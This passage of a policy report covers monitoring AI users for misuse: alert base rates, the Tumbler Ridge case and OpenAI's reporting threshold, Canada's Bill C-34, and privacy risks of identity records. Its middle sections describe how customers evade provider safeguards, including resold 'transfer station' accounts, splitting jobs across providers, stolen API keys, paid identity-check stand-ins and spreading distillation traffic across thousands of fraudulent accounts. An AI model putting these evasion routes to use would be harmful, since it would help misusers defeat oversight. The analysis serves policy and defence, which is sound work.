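The provider gets 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so under 1 percent of its alerts are correct. If it applies the same monitoring to 100,000 users of a restricted capability, of whom 1 in 1,000 is malicious, nearly half the alerts are correct.

| Illustrative case | All users | Users of a restricted capability |
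|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Malicious users | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | About 100,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.9% | 47% |
| Review time at 15 minutes per alert | About 25,000 hours | About 47 hours |

The example assumes that approved users are less honest than the public, because a dangerous capability attracts attackers and some get through vetting. Arguably, vetted users should be more honest. If vetting worked better and only 1 in 10,000 approved users was malicious, the provider would get nine correct alerts and 100 false ones, so only 8 percent would be correct. The amount of work is therefore a more reliable argument than the percentage of correct alerts. One person could investigate 109 alerts properly, whereas 100,000 would need a department, which would probably rush them.

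The false-alarm rate in the example is also harder to meet than it looks, because it is a rate per user, while classifiers judge individual messages. If each honest customer sends 1,000 messages a year and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, about 1 percent of those customers would trigger an alert within a year, ten times the rate assumed above.

A second check by a slower classifier helps. If it kept 90 percent of the correct alerts about the general public and 1 percent of the false ones, 810 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, if the first wrongly flags a crime novelist, the second probably will too.

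A provider's response to an alert should depend on how often such alerts are right. Software can refuse a single answer on weak evidence because an honest customer loses little and can rephrase the question. Closing an account needs better evidence, and sending the police to someone's home needs much better evidence. For the general public, this favours blocking the most dangerous answers automatically and having few people read conversations. Close monitoring, including routine human review, makes more sense for restricted cyber and biology tools, whose users have agreed to it in exchange for access.

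This works for harms that require a restricted capability, but shooting people doesn't require one. Someone who describes a plan for a shooting to an ordinary chatbot will be among the 100 million.

### What banks' reports achieve

American banks have reported suspicious activity to the government in large numbers for decades, and their record gives some indication of what reports from AI providers might achieve. The Cato Institute's figures imply about 100,000 reports for each investigation by the tax agency. The institute expects reporting by AI providers to do worse, because cyber work has no threshold as clear as the $10,000 in cash that banks use. A provider that faces penalties for missing a dangerous customer will report every doubtful case.

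Most of the banks' reports aren't about suspicious activity, so the ratio makes them look less useful than they are. In the 2023 financial year, FinCEN received about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions, which banks must file whether or not anything looks wrong, and about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. Only the suspicious activity reports resemble what an AI provider would send.

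Defenders of the system also reply that police mainly use the reports in investigations they have already opened, which a count of new tax cases leaves out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 review. More than 72 percent said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is serious evidence against the claim that the reports go unread, though investigators who used them might have solved their cases anyway.

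GAO also examined compliance costs at eleven banks, where they ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million in 2018. They came to about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest, which supports the complaint that compliance is a greater burden for small firms. The sample is too small to confirm or refute the Cato Institute's national figure of $59 billion.

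The closest parallel to AI monitoring is banks' monitoring for suspicious activity. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. Their software had produced about 16 million alerts in a year, from which staff filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Law enforcement got back to the typical bank on 4 percent of its reports. If that rate held across all 19 banks, roughly one alert in 600 led to a known follow-up. The institute has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful, and police don't always tell a bank when they use its report. Even so, staff evidently spend most of their effort dismissing alerts.

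Congress has tried to reduce the number of cash reports. According to the Cato Institute, in 1994 it ordered a cut of at least 30 percent, in 2001 it complained about the number again, and in 2020 it told the Treasury to reconsider the $10,000 threshold. A government that imposes a broad reporting duty on AI providers should expect similar difficulty narrowing it later.

Two features of the banking system would not suit AI providers. Suspicious activity reports are useful partly because investigators can search years of them by name, but a similar archive of flagged conversations would reveal far more about people than records of their cash deposits do. Banks also normally have 30 days to file a report, which is quick enough for money laundering but too slow for a threat to someone's life.

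### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then five children and a teaching assistant at a school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its misuse-detection systems had flagged the account (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026), and its staff had considered telling the police.

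OpenAI decided not to alert the police. Its rule was to refer a user to them only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the messages included references to gun violence and that employees had debated whether to alert the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

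Much of the monitoring process therefore worked. Software flagged the account, people reviewed it and OpenAI closed it, all well before the attack. But OpenAI failed to link the shooter's second account to the first. Its vice-president for global policy said that she had used the second account to get around the ban, and that the company discovered it only after the police announced her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). By then, OpenAI had been under the impression for eight months that the ban had dealt with her.

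The company was also slow to disclose the account after the attack. It met provincial officials the next day, at a meeting arranged before the attack, and the province says nobody from OpenAI mentioned the account. The day after the meeting, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to the website Seek Your Sounds. OpenAI says it approached the police proactively.

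By 26 February OpenAI had changed its policy, and it said that under the new policy it would have sent the messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised to the town. The provincial premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported.

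In September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Until a court or an investigator examines the messages, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's original decision was reasonable, or whether its new policy would have led to a different one.

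Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. The best reason to think it might have helped is that the police already knew the shooter from earlier mental health calls. If they had also seen the messages OpenAI had, they might have taken both the messages and that history more seriously.

### When a provider must tell the police

Canadian law let OpenAI decide whether to alert the authorities. The country's privacy legislation allows a private company to disclose personal information to them if it believes there is a risk of significant harm, but doesn't require it to, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. American law is similar for threats of violence. Communications providers may disclose messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but they are required to report only certain material,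 chiefly child sexual abuse images they know about.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It isn't clear that a chatbot counts as a hosting service, since the Act's drafters had in mind companies that store what users post.

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers threatened to legislate. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, told OpenAI that internal review alone wasn't enough when public safety was at stake. On 24 February the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published a memo, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), calling for immediate action to bring chatbots under a new version of a failed online safety bill. The government introduced its bill, C-34, on 10 June.

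Canada's Bill C-34 doesn't oblige a provider to report a dangerous user. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) says that chatbot services would have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in crises, such as when a user intends to harm someone. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) reads this part of the bill as a duty to publish policies and statistics rather than a duty to act. An Epoch Times opinion piece, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, says that a service's published safety plan must include any criteria it has for escalating cases to the police. A company could apparently comply by disclosing a threshold as high as the one OpenAI used in 2025.

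The bill does require the service to step in during a conversation if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, to self-harm, or to kill or seriously injure someone else. The service must immediately interrupt and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. This could help a user who is willing to talk, but it has no effect if the user closes the window, and nobody else learns of the threat.

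The law firm Osler, in *Bill C-34 at a glance*, says that the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. The interruption duty nevertheless seems to require software that examines every conversation as it happens, because a service must detect a threat before it can interrupt it, though the software can do this without keeping the conversation or showing it to anyone. The duty also falls on whoever operates the chatbot, who may be an application builder that rents its model and has no safety staff.

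The penalties are large enough to change behaviour. DLA Piper puts them at up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and higher for the most serious offences. But the bill is a long way from taking effect. The House of Commons heritage committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, and both chambers still have to pass it (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said on 1 December that he was open to reasonable amendments (Head Topics, *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*, 2026). The new regulator would then take about 18 months to set up, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*. The journalist Maria Cheng reports criticisms that include the long wait and the lack of detail.

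### How low to set the threshold

Privacy scholars had warned the government against going further. Law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that spotting dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing prompts and patterns in private exchanges, which the earlier bill deliberately avoided. The government had relied on that restraint to argue that the bill was constitutional. Geist also told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference when the service is a chatbot.

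However, OpenAI had already scanned the Tumbler Ridge conversations and its staff had discussed them, so a duty to report what reviewers have found would not by itself have exposed her messages to any new inspection within the company. Geist's objection is stronger against the probable side effects of such a duty. A company that can face penalties for missing a threat will scan, review and report more, as banks do. Lonely or desperate people may then stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

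OpenAI has defended a high threshold for reporting users to the police by arguing that a police visit can itself cause distress. In a hypothetical country, five million people use a chatbot, and five of them reveal a real plan to attack others. About 2,500 more write something that looks just as alarming, because they are angry, unwell or working on a novel. With a high threshold, the company might report two of the attackers and 50 of the others, while with a lower one it might report four attackers and 500 others. For each additional attacker reported under the lower threshold, the police would visit 225 more people who had planned nothing.

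Many people would accept 225 unnecessary visits to prevent a school shooting. They might accept fewer if some visits ended with armed officers confronting someone in a mental health crisis, or if the police had no legal power to hold the attacker and left after a conversation. The right threshold for reporting depends on how the police respond as well as on how accurate the classifier is. More false alarms are acceptable if reports go first to a specialist team that can check police and medical records and send a clinician than if they send out a patrol car.

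Dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent makes sense, since a company reading messages in June can hardly know what will happen in February. That change alone wouldn't have been enough in this case, given OpenAI's statement that it had found the planning neither imminent nor credible. Lawmakers could narrow the company's discretion by requiring a report whenever a human reviewer finds a credible threat to life, imminent or not, without requiring the company to search for threats. Someone outside the company also has to check how it judges credibility. A regulator could do this by reading a sample of the cases in which reviewers considered a referral and decided against it. The safety plans required by C-34 couldn't be used for this check because they can't contain personal information, but the proposed commission could summon witnesses and hear evidence about individual decisions.

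## Resellers, open-weight models and foreign hosts that escape the checks

A customer who fails a check, or wants to avoid one, can look for a similar service elsewhere. This is the main practical objection to having only a few providers run checks.

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two cases in which safeguards led users to choose other models. Researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. A researcher outside the United States who was working on bird flu used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimates that these weak models gave limited help, most of it clerical.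 Switching models undermines a check only to the extent that the alternative is as capable, and Zhipu's researchers had stronger alternatives than the bird flu researcher did.

### Routes around a check

The simplest way to escape the checks is to use somebody else's account. Anthropic found that a reseller was using one account as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. One of them drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A passport check on the account would have identified the reseller at best. Accounts can also be used without the owner's consent. For about three weeks, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters attacked other organisations using an API key stolen from a company that was a verified customer.

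A customer can also divide a job between providers. Zhipu sent its cyber challenges to another American developer's model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers, so neither company saw the whole project. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. That helps once a provider suspects something, but each part of a divided project may look too ordinary to raise suspicion.

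Gateways hide the end user even when nobody is trying to evade checks, because they forward many customers' requests through a few accounts. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of their own models. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. That customer did not intend to use an American model. Only Moonshot could have identified the customer, and it had good reason not to do so.

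People can use open-weight models without an account with a model company. If they run the model on rented chips, only the compute provider has a customer record. The billion-token misuse campaign costed earlier would need one eight-chip server for less than a week. If they run the model on their own computer, no one has a record. Ansari cites work by Gomes concluding that restricting access to open-weight models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk. Hosts in other countries can also run the same downloaded model for customers anywhere, who would notice little except perhaps a short delay.

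### The market in resold Claude

The fullest account of unofficial resale is Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, an investigation published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so developers there reach it through "transfer stations", overseas servers that forward their requests using accounts in permitted countries. They pay by WeChat or Alipay, usually 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage that Anthropic sells for $1. Qian puts the discounts at 70 to 90 percent. The buyers include professors, students, programmers, companies and hobbyists, and most just want a good coding assistant.

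Merchants open or buy accounts in bulk for the stations, other businesses provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and small resellers repackage the access for individuals on the shopping site Taobao. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. When Anthropic bans a station's accounts, the suppliers and customers are still there, and a replacement can be running within hours.

When forged documents and synthetic faces fail an identity check, agents recruit real people in poorer countries to pass it. Qian has no price for this service, but points to a black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a project that uses them to prove that each user is a distinct person. Dealers collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. If verified AI accounts cost $30 each, 20,000 of them would cost $600,000. A large company could easily afford that, but a station selling usage at 14 cents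 on the dollar might not. Dealers can also reuse the recruits' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts.

Access through a chain of middlemen costs less than the official price partly because of Anthropic's own pricing. Stations collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, resell unused quota, and divide flat-rate subscriptions among many users. Others use stolen cards, though Qian couldn't establish how many. This suggests that a provider could hurt the resale market without asking honest customers for a passport, by cutting free credits and limiting how much one subscription can be used.

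Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 of these reseller stations and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. One station's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with about 84 percent for the official version. Someone who buys through such a station to misuse a model may therefore get a much weaker one than the provider was trying to protect.

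Finally, the operator of a station can save every prompt and answer and sell them as training data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers have described cheap access as a way to attract customers and the logs as the real source of profit, but she could not verify that operators systematically collect and sell them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cautions that the investigation relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Anthropic's September report is a separate source that supports the claim, although Anthropic has a stake in the dispute. According to the report, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, used a shell company to run a resale service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

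### Copying by the million

Anthropic first gave figures for model copying in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers. One resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

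The September report named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers for five of them.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
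| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure, although some of the increase may come from better detection. Lawfare reports that, in between, Anthropic told American lawmakers that Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. That period overlaps with the table's, so the two Alibaba figures can't be added together.

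Watching accounts one by one doesn't work, because each account's average traffic can look ordinary. In the ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account, which is less than many students send. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from some 3,500 accounts. That is one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock, but a business's coding agent might do the same. If the accounts also carried other customers' requests, they would have looked busier than these averages suggest. In the February cases, Anthropic looked instead for what the accounts had in common, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts aimed at one skill.

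When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove them together. It can also demand identification when it sees signs of resale, and it bans accounts that don't comply. These identity checks make it more expensive to replace thousands of accounts, but they can't show who is behind the accounts if each holder is a real person who was paid to pass the check.

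Outsiders can't easily test any of these numbers, because Anthropic holds the logs. It says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, technical records and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms that had seen the same activity. The strongest outside support is an advisory that the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, published with the FBI and the national cybersecurity agency on 8 September. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the models each firm targeted and how the firm disguised its requests. CyberScoop reports that it describes systems that spread millions of requests over different accounts and platforms. The advisory is less independent than it appears if the agencies relied mainly on logs from the American developers. Earlier, in 2024, researchers at Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main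 partner, saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral method that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly. Some critics in the West called Anthropic hypocritical because AI developers train on other people's copyrighted work. These replies concern whether copying is wrong and don't explain the fake accounts, which are what matters for customer checks.

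It is less clear how much the copying helps. Anthropic says its experiments show that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't transfer. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of copied models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

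### The head start of closed models

How good an unchecked alternative is depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That December the UK's AI Security Institute, citing outside data, gave a range of four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and they describe general ability better than skill at hacking or biology. They still give an idea of how long a check can last:

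months of protection left = lag − months since a closed model first had the ability

If open-weight models trail closed models by three months, an ability that appeared in a closed model last week will stay behind the checks for almost three more months, and one that appeared six months ago is already available without them. If the lag is eight months, the first ability will stay behind the checks for almost eight more months and the second for two. Checks therefore delay unchecked access to each new ability, and most of their benefit comes from checking users of the newest models.

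The delay only postpones attacks unless defenders use it to fix weaknesses in software. If a new model is unusually good at finding these weaknesses, verified defenders can spend those months finding and fixing them before an open-weight model gives everyone the same ability.

Providers should also be able to drop a check once it no longer delays misuse. If any host can offer an equally capable model, demanding passports would take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and the misusers it hindered would mostly be those who didn't bother to switch providers. A law could require a regulator to compare restricted models with the best open-weight ones every three months and lift a check once the gap has closed for the ability it covers.

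The lag depends on the user's resources. Goemans and colleagues point out that extra computation at the time of use can shrink it. DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A well-funded group can afford both the extra tokens and the servers that the largest open-weight models need. An amateur may have to use a smaller model that runs on a home computer, so the effective lag for amateurs is longer. Test scores can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with those tests in mind.

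Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If they learn quickly from Claude's answers, fraudulent accounts shorten the lag before open-weight models catch up, and that lag is what makes checks worthwhile. In its letter to lawmakers, Anthropic claimed that Alibaba's campaign would bring forward the day when Chinese companies match the cyber skills of its Mythos Preview model. Nobody outside the companies can say by how many months, but the whole lag may be only three months, so even one would matter.

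### India's order of 2022

India provides an example of how firms respond when one country orders them to identify customers. On 28 April 2022 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record customers' verified names, addresses and contact details, their reasons for using the service, and the network addresses they were given. Firms had to keep these records for five years after a customer left, and failure to comply could bring up to a year in prison. A VPN hides a user's location by sending their internet traffic through another computer. Many VPN providers advertise that they keep no logs, so the order conflicted with their main selling point.

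ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers in early June. Surfshark and NordVPN announced soon afterwards that they would do the same, and Proton VPN left in September, shortly before the postponed deadline for customer records. They all kept their Indian customers. ExpressVPN, for example, offered an "India" connection from machines in Singapore and the UK that still gave users an Indian network address. The large cloud companies objected through their trade associations but kept their Indian data centres, which they couldn't move quickly and which served Indian businesses that wanted their data nearby. CERT-In exempted the VPNs that companies run for their own staff.

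The order seems to have produced no identity records for customers of the VPNs that left, and it made the servers harder for Indian police to reach. The government later targeted app stores too. In January 2025 TechCrunch reported that Apple and Google had removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after a home ministry order. No published study appears to have measured whether the 2022 order reduced cybercrime or helped investigators, so there is evidence of how firms responded but little about the effect on security.

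Compute providers with their own data centres resemble the cloud companies that stayed. Inference hosts that rent their chips are more like the VPN firms, because they can copy a model to rented servers in another country within hours. However, they have fewer places to move than VPN firms, because they need scarce chips rather than ordinary computers. The November 2026 export rule uses that dependence on chips to regulate foreign data centres, and the Remote Access Security Act would give this approach a firmer legal basis. But the rule applies only to customers linked to certain countries, so a criminal without those links can still use a host that does not check its customers.

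### Passing the duty down the chain

A model provider can use its contracts to require gateways to identify their customers, keep records, and close an end user's access on request. It can also ask them to attach a scrambled identifier for the end user to each request, which lets it recognise repeat users without learning who they are. OpenAI's API already has a field for this. Such terms suit an established gateway that wants to keep its access to models. They are useless against transfer stations, which lied to get their accounts, and weak against shell companies of the kind Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, because such a company would sign terms it did not intend to follow.

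Someone therefore has to test compliance. A provider could buy access from a reseller under an ordinary name and see whether the reseller asks for identification. It could also buy access from a transfer station and send a distinctive request, which would reveal one of the accounts behind the service. If a network has 20,000 accounts, finding one helps only if the provider can trace others from it.

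Contracts can also pass down rules about ownership. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies that are more than 50 percent controlled by owners from unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. A reseller that never asks its business customers who owns them can't apply that rule.

A law requiring resellers to identify their own customers would stop them from competing by asking customers for less information, and would make unregistered resale an offence in itself. American prosecutors can already convict someone of running an unlicensed money-transfer business without proving that the money came from crime. A similar offence for AI access would give payment companies and online shops a clear reason to drop unregistered sellers. It would have the least effect in China, where the problem is largest. Qian says transfer stations already break China's rules on registering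 AI services, but most operate untroubled because the authorities there aren't especially keen to stop them.

Registration is the natural remedy for open-weight hosts, since no model developer can impose checks on them by contract. A host would tell a regulator who owns it, which large models it serves and whom to contact about abuse. It would also identify customers who use models above a set capability level. Regulators could find the hosts through compute providers, which can ask any customer renting many chips whether it sells model outputs to others. Registration would close the easiest route to an unchecked model, which is to open an account at a commercial host with an email address. People who can set up their own server would still avoid the checks. They are fewer and more skilled, so registration would reduce the number of misusers but leave those who are hardest to catch.

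None of this applies to a host that moves abroad unless other governments cooperate. Ansari notes that countries acting together can recognise one another's checks and set up shared certification bodies. An Indian customer verified by a British host would then not need a second check at home, and a host in a country outside the arrangement would have trouble selling to customers inside it. In the Indian case, ExpressVPN moved to Singapore and the UK. Both have capable regulators, so an agreement among the three countries could have stopped the company from avoiding the checks by moving to either, though it could then have chosen a fourth country. Mutual recognition also leaves every member relying on the most careless one, because a check passed there would be valid in all of them.

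### How large an intermediary should be

A rule requiring every reseller to run checks would formally cover even a relay with a dozen customers. In practice that relay would never register, and honest resellers of the same size would close. An invented example shows why. Each reseller keeps 5 percent of its sales, each customer spends $20 a month, and a checking programme costs $10,000 plus $2 per customer in its first year.

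| Access resold in a year | Customers | Gross margin | Cost of checks | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | About 420 | $5,000 | $10,800 | 217% |
| $1 million | About 4,200 | $50,000 | $18,300 | 37% |
| $10 million | About 42,000 | $500,000 | $93,300 | 19% |

With a $100,000 threshold, the checks would cost a reseller just large enough to be covered more than twice what it earns. A $10 million threshold would cost little to enforce, since few resellers reach it, but each exempt reseller could hide up to 42,000 people behind its account. A threshold of about $1 million is easier to defend. Smaller resellers could be required only to tell the model provider that they resell and to attach an identifier for each customer. Companies under common ownership should be counted together, so that a large reseller can't avoid the checks by splitting itself into ten small ones.

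For open-weight hosts, the number of chips is a better measure than revenue because the compute provider already knows it. At $3 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $1.7 million a year, so a host of that size is roughly comparable to the $1 million reseller. The November export rule's limit, equal to 758 H100s, would be simpler to adopt because data centres already have to count some customers' chips against it. But a host of that size would pay about $20 million a year for chips, so the limit would exempt most of the newcomers that a misuser might turn to.

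Hosts too small to meet either threshold can still enable harm. One eight-chip server running all year provides about 70,000 chip-hours, enough for at least 60 of the billion-token campaigns. The argument for exempting its owner is that regulators couldn't supervise everyone who owns such a server.

An application builder whose program only summarises leases gives its users little freedom to misuse the model, so it could be exempt from the identification duty even if it is large. But a business that passes on a restricted cyber or biology capability should have to identify every user, however few it has, because one bad customer could do more damage than thousands at an ordinary gateway.

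## Protecting identity records and conversation logs

Every company that starts checking customers collects data worth stealing. If resellers and open-weight hosts had to run checks too, many more businesses would hold passport scans and private conversations, including some that have never protected data this sensitive. The risk to privacy depends largely on what these companies keep, how long they keep it, and whether they keep it all in one place.

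### Three stores of different sensitivity

| Store | Typical contents | What a thief gains | How long a provider needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Passport scans, selfies, company ownership papers | Material for opening accounts in the victim's name | Until the check and any appeal are over |
| Conversations | Prompts, outputs, uploaded files | Business secrets, health problems, unfixed software weaknesses | Weeks, or longer for an open investigation |
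| Compute records | Chip-hours, token counts, times of use | Hints about what a company is building | Years, if a regulator checks totals |

Compute records are the least sensitive. Cloud companies already hold most of them for billing, so a reporting duty adds little that a thief couldn't steal today. The records would still be useful to a rival, who could learn from them that a competitor had just started a job on 20,000 chips.

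Conversation logs are probably the most sensitive records, and they can leak separately from identity records. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, open to the internet. Removing names from such logs doesn't make them anonymous. AOL published 20 million searches in 2006 with a number in place of each user's name, and reporters identified a widow in Georgia from her searches.

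Linking identity records, conversation logs and usage records makes each of them more dangerous if stolen. Suppose a hospital engineer asks a model how to fix a weakness in the server that runs the hospital's drug pumps. A thief who steals only her passport scan learns just that she has an account. If her conversation mentions no names, a thief who steals only that learns of a weakness in one of thousands of hospitals. A thief who has both learns which hospital to attack and whose password to steal, and her usage records show when she is away from her desk.

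A thief who has both an identity vendor's files and a provider's files may not need a shared account number to match them. Suppose the vendor approves 50,000 of the provider's customers a day. If both companies record each approval to the second, the thief will usually find only one or two accounts that could match a given passport. Rounding the times has almost no downside, and it would leave about 35 candidates if they rounded to the minute and 50,000 if they kept only the date.

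### Stolen scans and bribed staff

The largest recent leak of identity documents involved IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks licences for car rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries. At the end of August 2026, a seller on a Russian crime forum advertised documents on more than 170 million people in North America, including 153 million driving licences, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs. The claim was plausible because a blank search of the seller's service returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, a total close to the advertised figure.

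Krebs found his own licence there, stamped with a date in June 2025 when he had travelled to a family funeral. He then searched for friends and relatives, with their permission. All nine whose licences he found had been travelling on or near the date on the scan. The dated scans were therefore a partial record of where people had been. American lawmakers made the same point in November, warning that foreign adversaries can "infer Americans' behavior through commercial data linked to government credentials" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*).

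IDScan.net has confirmed less than the seller claimed. Its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) says that an intruder had access to part of its cloud from 4 April to 2 September and that the breach was limited to one product, VeriScan. It does not say how many people were affected. The Record's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* reports that the company's original notice told search engines not to list it.

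If the intruder arrived in April 2026, Krebs's scan had been on the company's servers for at least nine months. VeriScan keeps records by default with no scheduled deletion, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers press five identity verification firms on data retention*. Automatic deletion isn't available on the $35-a-month Basic plan and starts with the Premium plan, at $65 per device per month. A regulator could require vendors to include automatic deletion in every plan.

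Prompt deletion would have limited the breach considerably, though it wouldn't have prevented it. The seller's stock of licences grew by nearly 400,000 in one day. If those were all new scans and the pace was typical, about 60 million licences were scanned during the five months of access that IDScan.net admits. Prompt deletion could have protected the other 93 million, but not those scanned while the intruder had access.

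Scammers obtained customer information, including images of government IDs, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase by bribing foreign employees, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025). The company's filing with the state of Maine, reproduced by the newsletter writer Molly White, lists 69,461 people affected and a breach date of 26 December 2024. Coinbase disclosed the theft in May 2025. The thieves had demanded $20 million, and Indian authorities arrested a former support agent in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

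Coinbase expected to pay between $180 million and $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per victim. Much of that was for reimbursing customers, so an AI company, which doesn't hold its customers' savings, would probably pay less. But even at $260 per victim, a tenth of the lower figure, a leak affecting 1 percent of the 50 million people in the earlier cost estimate would cost $130 million, more than the estimated $100 million for verifying all of them.

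Encryption doesn't stop theft by employees whose job is to open the files, but limiting how many files each employee can open per day would at least slow it. If each support agent could open 40 identity files a day, ten bribed agents would need about 174 days to copy as many as Coinbase lost.

Appeals create the same exposure, because someone has to look at the rejected document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had reached users' data through 5CA, a contractor, and that the affected users had all contacted its support or safety teams. The hackers obtained more than 70,000 people's government IDs, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). Providers should offer appeals, but they need to delete the evidence when they close each case.

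### The vendor that AI companies use

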